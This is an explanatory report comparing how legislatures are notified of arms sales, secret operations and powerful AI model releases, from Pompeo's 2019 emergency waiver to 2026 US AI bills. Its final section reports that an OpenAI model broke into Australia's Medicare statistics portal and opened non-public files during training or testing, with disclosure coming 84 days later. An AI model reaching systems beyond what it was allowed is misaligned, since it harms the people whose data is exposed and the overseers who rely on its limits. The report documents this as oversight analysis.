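On 24 May 2019 Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, declared an emergency because of threats from Iran. He ordered his department to immediately send Congress formal notice of 22 transfers worth about $8.1 billion, including all 15 that members of Congress had put on hold. One agreement would let Saudi Arabia help manufacture parts of Paveway guided bombs. The formal notices ended the informal stage, where holds operate, and the emergency waiver removed the review period that normally follows.

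The Senate passed resolutions against all 22 transfers on 20 June, none with more than 53 votes. On 17 July the House passed three of the resolutions, which covered guided bombs, missiles and bomb fuzes. President Trump vetoed the three on 24 July. The Senate tried to override the vetoes on 29 July, but no attempt won more than 46 votes.

Pompeo could have overridden the holds without declaring an emergency by sending ordinary notices and waiting up to 30 days. That wait would have ended by 23 June, more than three weeks before the House voted. Congress might have moved faster with a real deadline, as it did in 1986. But it would still have lacked the votes to override a Trump veto, so the waiver probably did not decide the outcome. The waiver mainly let the administration complete the sales before Congress could vote on them.

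Members of Congress asked the State Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, to investigate. Trump removed the inspector general, Steve Linick, in May 2020, before the review was complete. His temporary replacement stayed out of the case, and a third official, Diana Shaw, finished it that August.

Shaw found that Pompeo had followed the law, but Shaw's office did not examine whether the Iranian threats amounted to an emergency. It did not do so because the Arms Export Control Act does not define "emergency" and gives the president or secretary of state wide discretion to decide when one exists. A secretary complies by stating that there is an emergency and sending Congress a detailed justification.

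The inspector general's office was more critical of how the department had handled the danger to civilians, finding that officials had not fully assessed the risks of the guided munitions or taken the steps needed to reduce civilian casualties and address legal concerns. The department disagreed that it had to do so. It also withheld much of the classified part of the review, even from Congress, citing executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep internal deliberations secret. Congress therefore could not read some of the evidence needed to understand the review's main criticism. CNN (2020), which saw an uncensored copy of the unclassified part, reported that the department had also cut references to the amount of the arms transfers from the public version.

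### Emergency waivers from 2022 to 2026

Presidents had used the waiver before 2019, for sales to Israel, Kuwait, North Yemen and Saudi Arabia. President Biden's secretary of state, Antony Blinken, used it five times, and Marco Rubio used it more often under Trump. By 27 March 2026 the Congressional Research Service had listed these cases:

| Date of notice | Secretary of state | Buyer | Main items |
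|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2022 | Blinken | Ukraine | Ammunition |
| 8 December 2023 | Blinken | Israel | Tank rounds |
| 29 December 2023 | Blinken | Israel | Artillery rounds, fuzes and charges |
| 29 April 2024 | Blinken | Ukraine | Support for HAWK air defence missiles |
| 10 May 2024 | Blinken | Ukraine | Three HIMARS rocket launchers |
| 28 February 2025 | Rubio | Israel | Bulldozers, bombs and guidance kits |
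| 6 March 2026 | Rubio | Israel | Bombs |
| 19 March 2026 | Rubio | UAE (four notices) | Counter-drone system, radar, air-to-air missiles, F-16 munitions |
| 19 March 2026 | Rubio | Jordan | Aircraft and munitions support |
| 19 March 2026 | Rubio | Kuwait | Air and missile defence radars |

Blinken's sales to Israel in December 2023 were much smaller than Pompeo's package. The tank rounds cost about $106 million and the artillery components $147.5 million. His department cited "the urgency of Israel's defensive needs" in the war with Hamas. But some Democrats wanted to make a separate $14.3 billion of aid to Israel depend on steps to protect civilians, as PBS News' *The Biden administration once again bypasses Congress on an emergency weapons sale* (2023) reported. The waivers removed a chance for Congress to debate the weapons when some in the president's own party were asking for conditions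 on aid.

They also saved little time under the law, because Israel's formal review period is only 15 days. An administration that expects a hold saves more time, because it can also skip the informal stage, which has no fixed end.

An administration can add to an emergency sale after it is approved. In February 2025 the Trump administration told Congress it would add more items, including another 10,000 artillery rounds, to the sale to Israel that Blinken had approved under his second waiver in December 2023.

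The seven notices of March 2026 came within three weeks of the start of the war with Iran, which makes the claim of an emergency more plausible. Several covered equipment for defending against aircraft, missiles or drones. But the law requires only that the sale be needed immediately, not that the weapons arrive quickly, so a secretary can declare an emergency over equipment that the buyer will not receive for years.

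Congress has limited a related power more strictly than the emergency waiver. Under that power, the president can make arms sales that other laws forbid, but only if he finds them vital to national security, and only up to $750 million a year in total and $500 million for any one country. The emergency waiver has no limit on value or number of uses, and it requires no consultation. Pompeo's single emergency declaration covered sales worth more than ten times the $750 million yearly limit.

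Congress still receives information under an emergency waiver. The notice must describe the emergency and the national security interests involved, and anyone can compare that account with later events.

### Sales too small to notify

An administration can avoid both the formal notice and the waiver by keeping each sale below the notification threshold. The inspector general's review found 4,221 such transfers to Saudi Arabia and the UAE since January 2017, worth an estimated $11.2 billion. That is more than the $8.1 billion of emergency sales that caused the 2019 dispute.

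The average transfer was worth about $2.7 million, far below the $14 million threshold. Many were probably routine orders that nobody had divided to avoid Congress, unlike the lots that Oliver North planned in the Iran affair. But the department had also approved parts for precision-guided munitions in these small transfers while members were holding up larger sales of the same kind of item. This broke no law. A hold applies to a particular sale that Congress has been told about, so it does not stop the buyer from getting similar items in smaller orders.

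In March 2024 the Washington Post reported a similar pattern with Israel. Officials had told members of Congress in a classified briefing that the United States had approved and delivered more than 100 separate sales since the war in Gaza began in October 2023. The government had announced only two, the emergency sales of December 2023. The notification thresholds for Israel are also higher than those for Saudi Arabia and the UAE, so a single order of major equipment could reach almost $25 million without formal notice.

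A country at war places many orders, so the number of sales alone does not show that officials were hiding anything. But the law applies its threshold to each sale separately. A hundred orders worth $20 million each would supply $2 billion of major equipment to Israel without any review period. A threshold based on the total sold to each buyer over a year would close this gap, but committees would then have to review many routine orders, including spare parts.

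### The hold on bombs for Israel in September 2026

On 15 September 2026 the Trump administration informally notified Congress of a plan to sell Israel $2.8 billion of weapons, including 40,000 bombs of 2,000 pounds each. The Biden administration had paused transfers of bombs this size to Israel because it feared mass casualties, a decision it could make without legislation from Congress.

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, announced a hold the next day in a statement published by the committee's Democrats, *Meeks Places Hold on Trump Administration’s $2.8 Billion Bomb Sale to Israel* (2026). He raised concerns about how Israel might use the bombs in crowded parts of Gaza and Lebanon, and said the administration had not given enough assurance that Israel would obey American law and protect civilians. He concluded, "I therefore will not clear this sale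 at this time." His public announcement let human rights groups and other outsiders respond weeks before a formal notice would normally have reached them.

Jeanne Shaheen, the top Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, soon placed her own hold, Scott (2026) reported on 20 September in *Senate Democrat Jeanne Shaheen Joins Gregory Meeks in Blocking $2.8 Billion Weapons*. The word "blocking" overstates what she and Meeks could do. According to ABC News' *Top Democrat places hold on Trump administration's plan to sell heavy bombs* (2026), Meeks's objection would probably not affect the sale, because Rubio could send the formal notice and declare an emergency, as he had for nearly $3 billion of weapons for Israel in 2025.

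Rubio did not need to declare an emergency to proceed without Meeks's clearance. In February 2025 his department had formally notified Congress of more than $7 billion of weapons for Israel before Meeks had cleared them. If it did the same with the bombs, Congress would have 15 days to respond before the government could make its formal offer. Senators could force a vote on a resolution to block the sale after five days, but the Republican majority on Meeks's committee could keep a resolution from reaching the House floor. Democrats won the House in the November 2026 elections and are due to take over the committee in January. They could then send a resolution to the full House while any of the bombs remain undelivered, though Trump could still veto it.

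## How parliaments outside the United States are told of arms exports and secret operations

Congress hears of a large American arms sale shortly before the buyer receives a formal offer. Sweden consults legislators earlier, often before the company has a deal, and binds them to secrecy. The Netherlands and Germany inform their parliaments after approving the export, but members can then discuss it openly.

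### Sweden: secret advice before the deal

Sweden's Inspectorate of Strategic Products (ISP) decides whether companies may export weapons. In 1984 the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, voted to set up an advisory board on these exports, and the government turned it into the Export Control Council in 1996. Every party in the Riksdag has a seat on the Council. According to ISP's *Our councils*, the Council has twelve members, who must follow the same confidentiality rules as the agency's staff.

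A company must tell the agency at least four weeks before it submits a tender or signs an export contract, and the agency can forbid it to proceed. The agency can also give a company a preliminary yes or no about a sensitive country. The agency's director-general may consult the Council before it answers. The foreign ministry then briefs members on the buyer, the defence ministry explains the military side, and the members give their opinion. The Swedish Government's *Strategic Export Controls in 2025* (2026), an annual report to parliament, justifies the secrecy on commercial grounds, since the exporter could lose the deal if it became public at this stage.

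Council members can therefore object before anyone has made a commitment to the buyer. But they can only advise, whereas a senior member of Congress can use a hold to delay a sale. The director-general, who chairs the Council, chooses most of the cases it discusses and has to consult it only before passing an application to the government for a decision. In 2025 the Council met five times and considered six matters, while Sweden delivered military equipment to 61 countries. Members can at least check the other cases, because they may read the papers on every licence application and the director-general reports every decision to them.

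Because the discussions are secret, outsiders cannot tell how often the Council has changed a decision. The best-known case, in which a Swedish government research agency helped to plan an arms factory in Saudi Arabia, is discouraging. Swedish public radio revealed the agency's role in March 2012. The Local's *Riksdag parties informed of arms deal* (2012) reported that officials had told the Council about it in May 2010. Björn Leivik, a member from the governing Moderate party who was at the meeting, recalled that there was little debate because Sweden already had an agreement with the Saudis.

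The outcry began only when reporters exposed the project, and the defence minister, Sten Tolgfors, resigned within weeks. Politicians from all the parties sat on a body that had known about the plan for almost two years, which probably made it harder for the opposition to attack the government. President Bush could similarly defend his surveillance programme by saying that congressional leaders had been briefed.

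Palmecentret (2015), the Swedish labour movement's centre for international work, wanted clearer rules on when the agency must contact the Council, and more consultations without secrecy. It also supported having parliament publicly question ministers and the agency's head about exports that set a precedent. The commercial argument for secrecy is strong while a company is competing for a contract, but much weaker once it has signed one.

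### The Netherlands: quick letters about large licences

The Dutch government writes to the House of Representatives when it issues certain high-value arms export licences, so members do not have to wait for its annual report. Its *Dutch arms export policy in 2014* (2017) lists the letters sent that year under an "accelerated parliamentary notification procedure". The government was still sending them in 2019, according to its *Dutch arms export policy in 2019* (2021).

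Even when a government quickly informs parliament of an arms export licence, members may not debate it for months. On 10 June 2024 the Dutch trade minister informed the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, of a licence to export military equipment to Egypt. The record of a committee debate shows that members discussed this letter together with another dated 5 November, so the debate took place at least five months after the licence was issued.

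There is no clear case of a letter leading the Dutch government to change its mind about an export. The closest candidate came in August 2025, when the government withdrew three licences for naval exports to Israel. According to Dutch News' *Netherlands withdraws three navy export licences to Israel* (2025), this was days before members interrupted their summer recess for an emergency debate on Gaza. The timing suggests that ministers may have wanted to avoid criticism in parliament, but they also faced lawsuits, and an appeal court had already blocked exports of F-35 parts to Israel. Nothing links the withdrawal to the notification procedure. The withdrawal does show that a government can revoke a licence after issuing it, so parliament may still be able to argue for revocation when it is notified late.

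### Germany: notice after approval

In July 2011 the German press reported that the government had approved the export of 200 Leopard 2 tanks to Saudi Arabia. Three Green members of the Bundestag, Germany's elected chamber, asked whether this was true. The government refused to answer because the decision belonged to the Federal Security Council, a cabinet committee that met in secret under the chancellor. The three members, Hans-Christian Ströbele, Katja Keul and Claudia Roth, took the government to court.

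The Federal Constitutional Court (2014) agreed that the Bundestag has a right to ask about arms exports and that the government generally has a duty to answer. Members cannot hold ministers to account without knowing what the ministers have done. But the court held that this duty begins only once the Federal Security Council has made its final decision.

The court's main reason was the separation of powers. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, allows companies to export weapons of war only with the permission of "the Federal Government". If members knew about a pending application, they could put pressure on ministers and in effect share a decision that the constitution gives to the government alone. The court called this co-governing, and saw parliament's role as judging completed decisions. It accepted that members' interest in information is especially high before the decision, according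 to the Federal Constitutional Court's summary of the judgment, *Right of Bundestag members to be informed of exports of military equipment* (2014). But it refused to protect that interest, because members would use the information to influence the outcome.

The judgment also gives practical reasons for secrecy. A foreign government may not want others to know what it plans to buy, and it could take a public refusal as an insult. Once a planned sale becomes known, another country may press Germany to stop it, or a rival company may offer the buyer a lower price. The court treated a company's negotiations as a business secret, protected by the constitutional right to pursue an occupation.

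If a member of parliament asks about an approved arms export, the German government must disclose the type and number of weapons, the buyer, the German companies involved and the total size of the deal. It can still keep its reasons, the ministers' votes and the unit price secret. The court thought ministers would stop speaking frankly about a buyer's stability or human rights record if their views might soon become public. The government does not have to disclose refusals. In exceptional cases it may also keep an approval secret, but it must then explain why.

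The court's reasoning is weakest on advance queries, in which a company asks whether the government would be likely to approve an export. A favourable answer does not bind the government, so the court treated the matter as undecided and let the answer stay secret. But companies rely on these answers. The court accepted expert evidence that negotiations have usually finished by the time a company applies for the permit, and that in most cases it has already signed the contract. This supports the court's view that disclosure after approval does little commercial harm, but it also means that the Bundestag usually hears of a sale when stopping it would be expensive. A 2014 commentary by the German broadcaster DW argued that members should take part in discussions about sending tanks to a crisis area, not just be told afterwards.

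For arms exports, the court rejected confidential briefings to a small committee, similar to those in Sweden or those American presidents give the Gang of Eight, although they could have avoided some of these problems. Members outside the committee would have lost their right to ask questions, and voters would have learned nothing. The court noted that the opposition asks most of the questions meant to hold a government to account, and that without publicity such oversight "no longer has a sanctioning effect in practice". German members therefore learn less than Swedish Council members and learn it later, but they can use what they know in public.

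The court decided that the government should have told Ströbele whether it had approved the tank exports to Saudi Arabia, and told Keul whether it had approved exports to Algeria. Roth lost, mostly because her questions concerned the government's reasons and its talks with other countries. Germany never delivered the tanks, but the controversy had begun with a press leak, so the case is not evidence that official notice works. There is also no well-documented case of the government reversing an approval because it had notified the Bundestag.

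While the case was pending, the government promised to report approvals within two weeks, without waiting for questions. The economics ministry later listed the letters, including three from January to April 2015 (BMWi, 2021). A new National Security Council took over these decisions in January 2026. Its rules keep the duty to report approvals in writing and let officials explain them orally afterwards (Bundesregierung, *Einsetzung des Kabinettausschusses Nationaler Sicherheitsrat und Geschäftsordnung des Nationalen Sicherheitsrates*, 2025). But they set no deadline and cover only exports that have come before the council.

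The German government's annual arms export report, *Rüstungsexportbericht 2025* (2026), describes a growing use of general licences, which let companies ship certain goods, mainly to EU and some NATO countries, without a separate decision each time. These licences covered roughly €4.7 billion of the €13.3 billion of exports that the government counted as approved in 2025. Parliament learns of these exports mainly through statistics. Similarly, the US Congress receives no formal notice of sales below the American thresholds.

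German law sometimes requires earlier notice. Article 23 of the Basic Law entitles the Bundestag to information on European Union matters as early as possible. In a 2022 case about an EU naval operation in the Mediterranean, the Federal Constitutional Court held that a government withholding such information must tell the Bundestag that it is doing so and give reasons, so that members at least know there is something to ask about.

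### Secret operations in Britain and Germany

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both houses of Parliament. It oversees the intelligence agencies, including MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, as well as the National Cyber Force. No law requires the government to tell the committee about an operation in advance, whereas American law normally requires advance notice of covert action.

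The Justice and Security Act 2013 lets the UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examine an operation in three situations: the committee and the prime minister agree that the operation is over and of significant national interest, the prime minister asks the committee to examine it, or the agencies volunteer information. In July 2025 the committee acknowledged that it may have no right to demand information on current operations, but said ministers had let it examine them "on numerous occasions". Early notice therefore depends on ministers' goodwill.

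Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament can publish its findings only after the government has checked the text. According to the committee's *Annual Report 2022–2023* (2023), the intelligence agencies can ask it to remove material that would damage their work, for example by revealing sources or targets. The prime minister then reviews the report before publication. In March 2025 the committee sent the prime minister its report on Iran and asked for a reply within ten days, but the report was not published until July (Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament, 2025). Boris Johnson received the committee's report on Russia in October 2019, when he was prime minister, but did not clear it before that December's election. It was published in July 2020.

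The committee also depends on the government for its staff. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament (2025) complained that the Cabinet Office, parts of which the committee oversees, controlled its staffing and resources. *Watching the Watchers*, a set of reform proposals from June 2026, called for stronger investigatory powers and an end to delays in publishing reports, preferably through a new law.

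Germany's Parliamentary Oversight Panel has a broader right to information. A 2009 law requires the government to inform the panel comprehensively about the intelligence services' general activities and about events of particular importance. The panel can also request reports on other matters, read files and question staff. The government may still withhold material to protect sources or its own deliberations. The law does not require the government to notify the panel before an operation begins.

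Panel members must keep what they hear secret, even after they leave the panel. They may publicly assess a particular matter only if two thirds of the members present agree beforehand. If they do, any member can publish a dissenting view. Since the governing parties normally hold a majority on the panel, opposition members usually need some of their votes to criticise an operation in public.

Other members of the Bundestag can still ask about intelligence work. Two opposition parties investigating the 1980 bombing of Munich's Oktoberfest asked the government about informants, and in 2017 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government had wrongly refused to answer some of their questions. The government could normally refuse if an answer would expose an informant, but the court allowed for rare exceptions. Such questions help members investigate the past more than influence current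 operations.

There is no well-documented public case of the British committee or the German panel stopping an operation by objecting to it. Secrecy might hide such cases, but they are probably rare, because neither body has a general right to be told of operations in advance.

### What a parliamentary system changes

In a parliamentary system, the government needs a majority in parliament to support or at least tolerate it, and parliament can remove it. The German court listed the Bundestag's other tools as questions, debates, resolutions and control of the budget. Congress has similar tools, but it can remove a president only through impeachment for serious misconduct, not over a policy dispute, and conviction takes two thirds of the Senate.

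This should make notice more powerful in a parliamentary system, but the majority usually consists of the governing parties. Its members want their own ministers to succeed, and many hope to become ministers. The president's opponents may control one or both chambers of Congress, but in most parliaments the members most eager to object to a notice lack the votes to act on it, so they depend on publicity. Secret notice to a committee with a government majority is therefore especially weak.

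Sweden often has minority governments, so ministers have more reason to consult other parties, and companies benefit if export policy survives a change of government. In a German coalition, ministers from different parties can object to an export inside the cabinet committee, so the most serious argument about a sale may happen before the Bundestag hears of it.

When members of a parliamentary majority do rebel, they can have more effect than Congress. In August 2013 David Cameron, the British prime minister, recalled Parliament to seek support for military action against Syria after a chemical attack near Damascus. The House of Commons refused by 285 votes to 272, with 39 members of his coalition voting against him. Cameron dropped the plan at once, although the vote did not legally bind him. The vote in Congress in June 2026 to end the war with Iran had no such effect on President Trump.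 Unlike Trump, Cameron needed the continued support of the legislators who had defeated him. But Cameron's plan was public, and a government planning a secret operation would not hold such a vote.

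## 2023 to 2026: who is told before a powerful AI model is released

In 2023, governments began requiring companies to give notice of powerful AI models. Companies send these notices to executive agencies or publish them, and legislatures receive at most a summary later. No rule adopted since then gives lawmakers a review period like the 30 days Congress has for most large arms sales.

### The American order of October 2023

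President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies had to report how they protected a model from theft, who held its weights, and the results of tests in which experts tried to make it do something dangerous.

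The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. The order did not give officials power to stop a release, require companies to wait after reporting, or provide for passing the reports on to Congress.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The notification duties of 1974 are still in force because Congress put them in a statute, which a president cannot revoke alone.

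### Notice to the European Commission

The European Union put its rule in a statute, the AI Act. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, the EU rushed to revise the draft after ChatGPT appeared so that it would cover similar models. The finished act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of Biden's figure.

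The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Before training starts, companies plan how much computing power they will use, so notice can be due months before release, earlier than under any American rule in force. But the notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold, and the Commission can tell little from that about what the model can do.

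The Commission can order a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict access to a model, or withdraw it from the European market, but developers do not need its approval to release a model. Developers must also report serious incidents to the Commission without undue delay.

The European Parliament does not receive notices about individual models. It has a role only if the Commission wants to change the threshold. Parliament then has three months to object, and it can block the change on its own. The US Supreme Court struck down this kind of veto for Congress in *Chadha*. Parliament's veto applies to the general rule, so Parliament cannot use it against a particular model.

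### California, New York and Illinois

With no federal rule in place after January 2025, American states wrote their own. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and also uses the 10²⁶ threshold. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, a developer must publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, covering the model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, and the results of any catastrophic risk assessment. The law sets no minimum gap between report and release, so a company can publish the report on the day it releases the model.

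Developers must report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public.

SB 53 also requires developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Summaries are normally due every three months, but a company can set another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The state may therefore learn about a model the public has never seen. But the summary can easily arrive weeks after employees began relying on the model, and the company decides what its assessment examines.

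Very little of this reaches the state legislature. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send lawmakers and the governor an anonymized, aggregated report each year on the incidents it has reviewed. A legislator could learn that developers had reported four incidents, but not which companies or models were involved. The report does not have to cover the internal deployment summaries, and the law exempts the companies' submissions from public records requests.

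New York's RAISE Act started out stronger. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text much closer to California's. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive the reports and publish its own findings each year.

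Illinois followed in 2026. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three state laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a company's published account of how it will test for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them.

| | What triggers notice | When it is due | Who receives it | Can officials stop a release? | What reaches a legislature |
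|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | Training, or planning to train, above 10²⁶ operations | During development | Commerce Department | No | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | Training above 10²⁵ operations | Within two weeks of passing the threshold or expecting to | European Commission | Yes, by restricting or withdrawing a model | No individual notices |
| California SB 53 | Release of a model above 10²⁶ operations; incidents; internal risk assessments | By release; 15 days or 24 hours; usually quarterly | The public; Office of Emergency Services | No | Yearly anonymous report on incidents |
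| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Release of a model above 10²⁶ operations; incidents | By release; 72 hours | The public; Department of Financial Services | No | The office's yearly published findings |

### The June 2026 order

The Trump administration had opposed state rules of this kind, but in 2026 it decided it wanted to see some models early. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, traces this change to an announcement in April about Mythos, a new AI model from Anthropic, which was unusually good at hacking.

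Trump was about to sign an order creating a voluntary reporting system for advanced models when he delayed it, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). He signed a slimmer version on 2 June. Earlier drafts had provided for government access to certain frontier models 90 days before release. The final order cut this to 30 days and expressly rejected mandatory licensing, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*.

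Unlike the review period for arms sales, these 30 days are a maximum, and a company can offer the government less time or none. But the government gets the model itself to test, which is far more informative than the short justification Congress receives for an arms sale.

### Commerce and the two Anthropic models

Ten days later, on 12 June, the administration showed that it could also restrict a model against its developer's wishes. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar anyone who was not an American national from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026).

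The ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in allied countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A day later, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, probably because it could not reliably check every user's nationality.

On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, relaxed the ban in a letter that let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, along with their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). He lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

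The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally govern goods and technology leaving the country. American rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Lawfare, a website on national security law, said the department's action was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog found the law a poor fit. A user of an AI model receives answers that do not exist until someone asks a question, and the Commerce Department's export control bureau had said that potential access to such information did not count as releasing it. The department could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items. But the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule, which Trump's officials had rescinded in May 2025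 as too burdensome.

Just Security, another legal website, said it was unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic among American developers. Some observers suspected a link to the company's dispute with the defence department, which had labelled it a supply chain risk in February.

On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations vetted by the government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Center for American Progress argued that the scheme had become "de facto licensing" and was voluntary in name only. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in October.

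The evidence for that view is strong, though informal licensing differs importantly from formal licensing. A company applying for an arms export licence knows which products need one and which office decides, whereas a developer in the summer of 2026 knew only that the government had forced one competitor to withdraw its models and persuaded another to limit a release.

### A framework nobody outside could read

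The June order called for a framework setting out how the government would test models. On 4 August officials went through it at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies, but decided not to publish it, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

Some details of the advance testing system leaked. Sources told Axios on the day of the meeting that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks (*Scoop*, 2026), but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It also leaves out open models, which is strange because nobody can withdraw their weights after release.

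In September another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that even the participating companies, which had seen and commented on a draft, were relying largely on memory of the final version. The framework also had no process for publicly reporting real-world harm caused by unreleased models. A breach at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, had just shown why such a process might be needed.

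The public was meanwhile losing another source of information. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, used to publish some of its reviews of AI models. Administration officials told it to pause the reviews while they carried out the June order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

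Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued four federal agencies to find out which companies took part, how the government chose them and what legal authority it had for the reviews, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

Parts of such a framework could reasonably stay secret. A published list of hacking tests would help a developer train its model to pass them, and might give attackers ideas. But these reasons hardly apply to the definition of a model that needs testing, or to the names of the agencies involved.

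It is unclear what officials told Congress about the framework or the June ban. Some members may have received private briefings, but neither of the older notification duties entitled them to one. The arms sales law requires notice when the government allows a weapon to go abroad, whereas the Commerce Department was stopping a product from reaching foreigners. Testing a company's model with its agreement is not covert action. The main law on commercial export controls requires a yearly report to Congress, but does not generally require the department to warn members before restricting a product. Members without a private source would have learned of the ban at about the same time as Anthropic's customers.

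### Who would receive notice under the federal bills

Several bills would replace this improvised system with a statute, and they differ most in who would receive the information.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over material such as code and weights on request. Developers that released a model without doing so would be fined at least $1 million a day. This is the only one of the bills discussed here that makes cooperation with federal testing a condition of release, but a model would not have to pass the tests. The energy secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment and update it every year.

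Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, chose the Commerce Department as the agency to be told. In June 2026 they released a broad discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. The narrower FRONTIER Act followed in July.

The July text, printed as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), borrows heavily from California. It uses the 10²⁶ threshold, which officials could raise but not lower, and requires a public report before or at release. Developers would report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The largest spenders would also send summaries of the risks from internal deployment every quarter, unless the under secretary agreed to another schedule. The commerce secretary would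 appoint the under secretary, so the Senate would apparently not hold a confirmation hearing where it could ask how the office would work.

One exception would matter for models like Mythos. A developer that, for security reasons, first offers a model to a few customers under a confidentiality agreement could delay the public report until a wider release, but would still have to send the report to the under secretary. Advance notice of what might be the most dangerous models would therefore go only to the executive branch.

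The bill also deals with the power that the Commerce Department improvised in June. The secretary could suspend the development, release or internal deployment of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. That means, roughly, a present danger that a single incident would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new one. The developer could demand a quick hearing and then go to court.

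Congress would receive a copy of every order and a report every six months on how the secretary was using the power. This would be a real improvement on June 2026. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds, so an export control letter like the one to Anthropic would be unlawful if its justification was an imminent catastrophe. An administration could still give a different national security reason. The June ban also lasted only 18 days, so a provisional order, which requires just a preliminary determination, could have covered the whole period.

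Congress would learn about ordinary incidents much more slowly, through a yearly report containing only anonymous, combined information, as in California. The first report would be due by 1 January 2028. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on incident reporting and outside audits. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, so state legislators could lose even the limited summaries they are about to start receiving.

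A third proposal would keep the state laws. On 19 November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and create emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) did not name the agency that would receive the reports, and Beyer said the sponsors were still taking advice on the text.

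| | Who receives notice from developers | Who could stop a release | What Congress would receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Department of Energy | Nobody, once the developer takes part in testing | A plan for permanent oversight, updated yearly |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | The public; Commerce Department | Commerce secretary, temporarily, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Every emergency order; half-yearly reports on their use; a yearly anonymous report on incidents |
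| SAFE AI Act (November 2026 outline) | Not named in the announcement | The government, under emergency authority | Not stated in the announcement |

None of these bills would require a company or agency to tell Congress about a model before its release, though other proposals would. Progress has also been slow. House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

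### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows how late a company can give notice when it chooses the timing. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It opened public and non-public files, according to the government's account in Coker (2026), *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days later.

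According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting and OpenAI's statement, OpenAI discovered the breach only in mid-August, when the Hugging Face incident led it to review earlier training and testing. It then waited nearly four more weeks to finish investigating before giving a detailed account. It later said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

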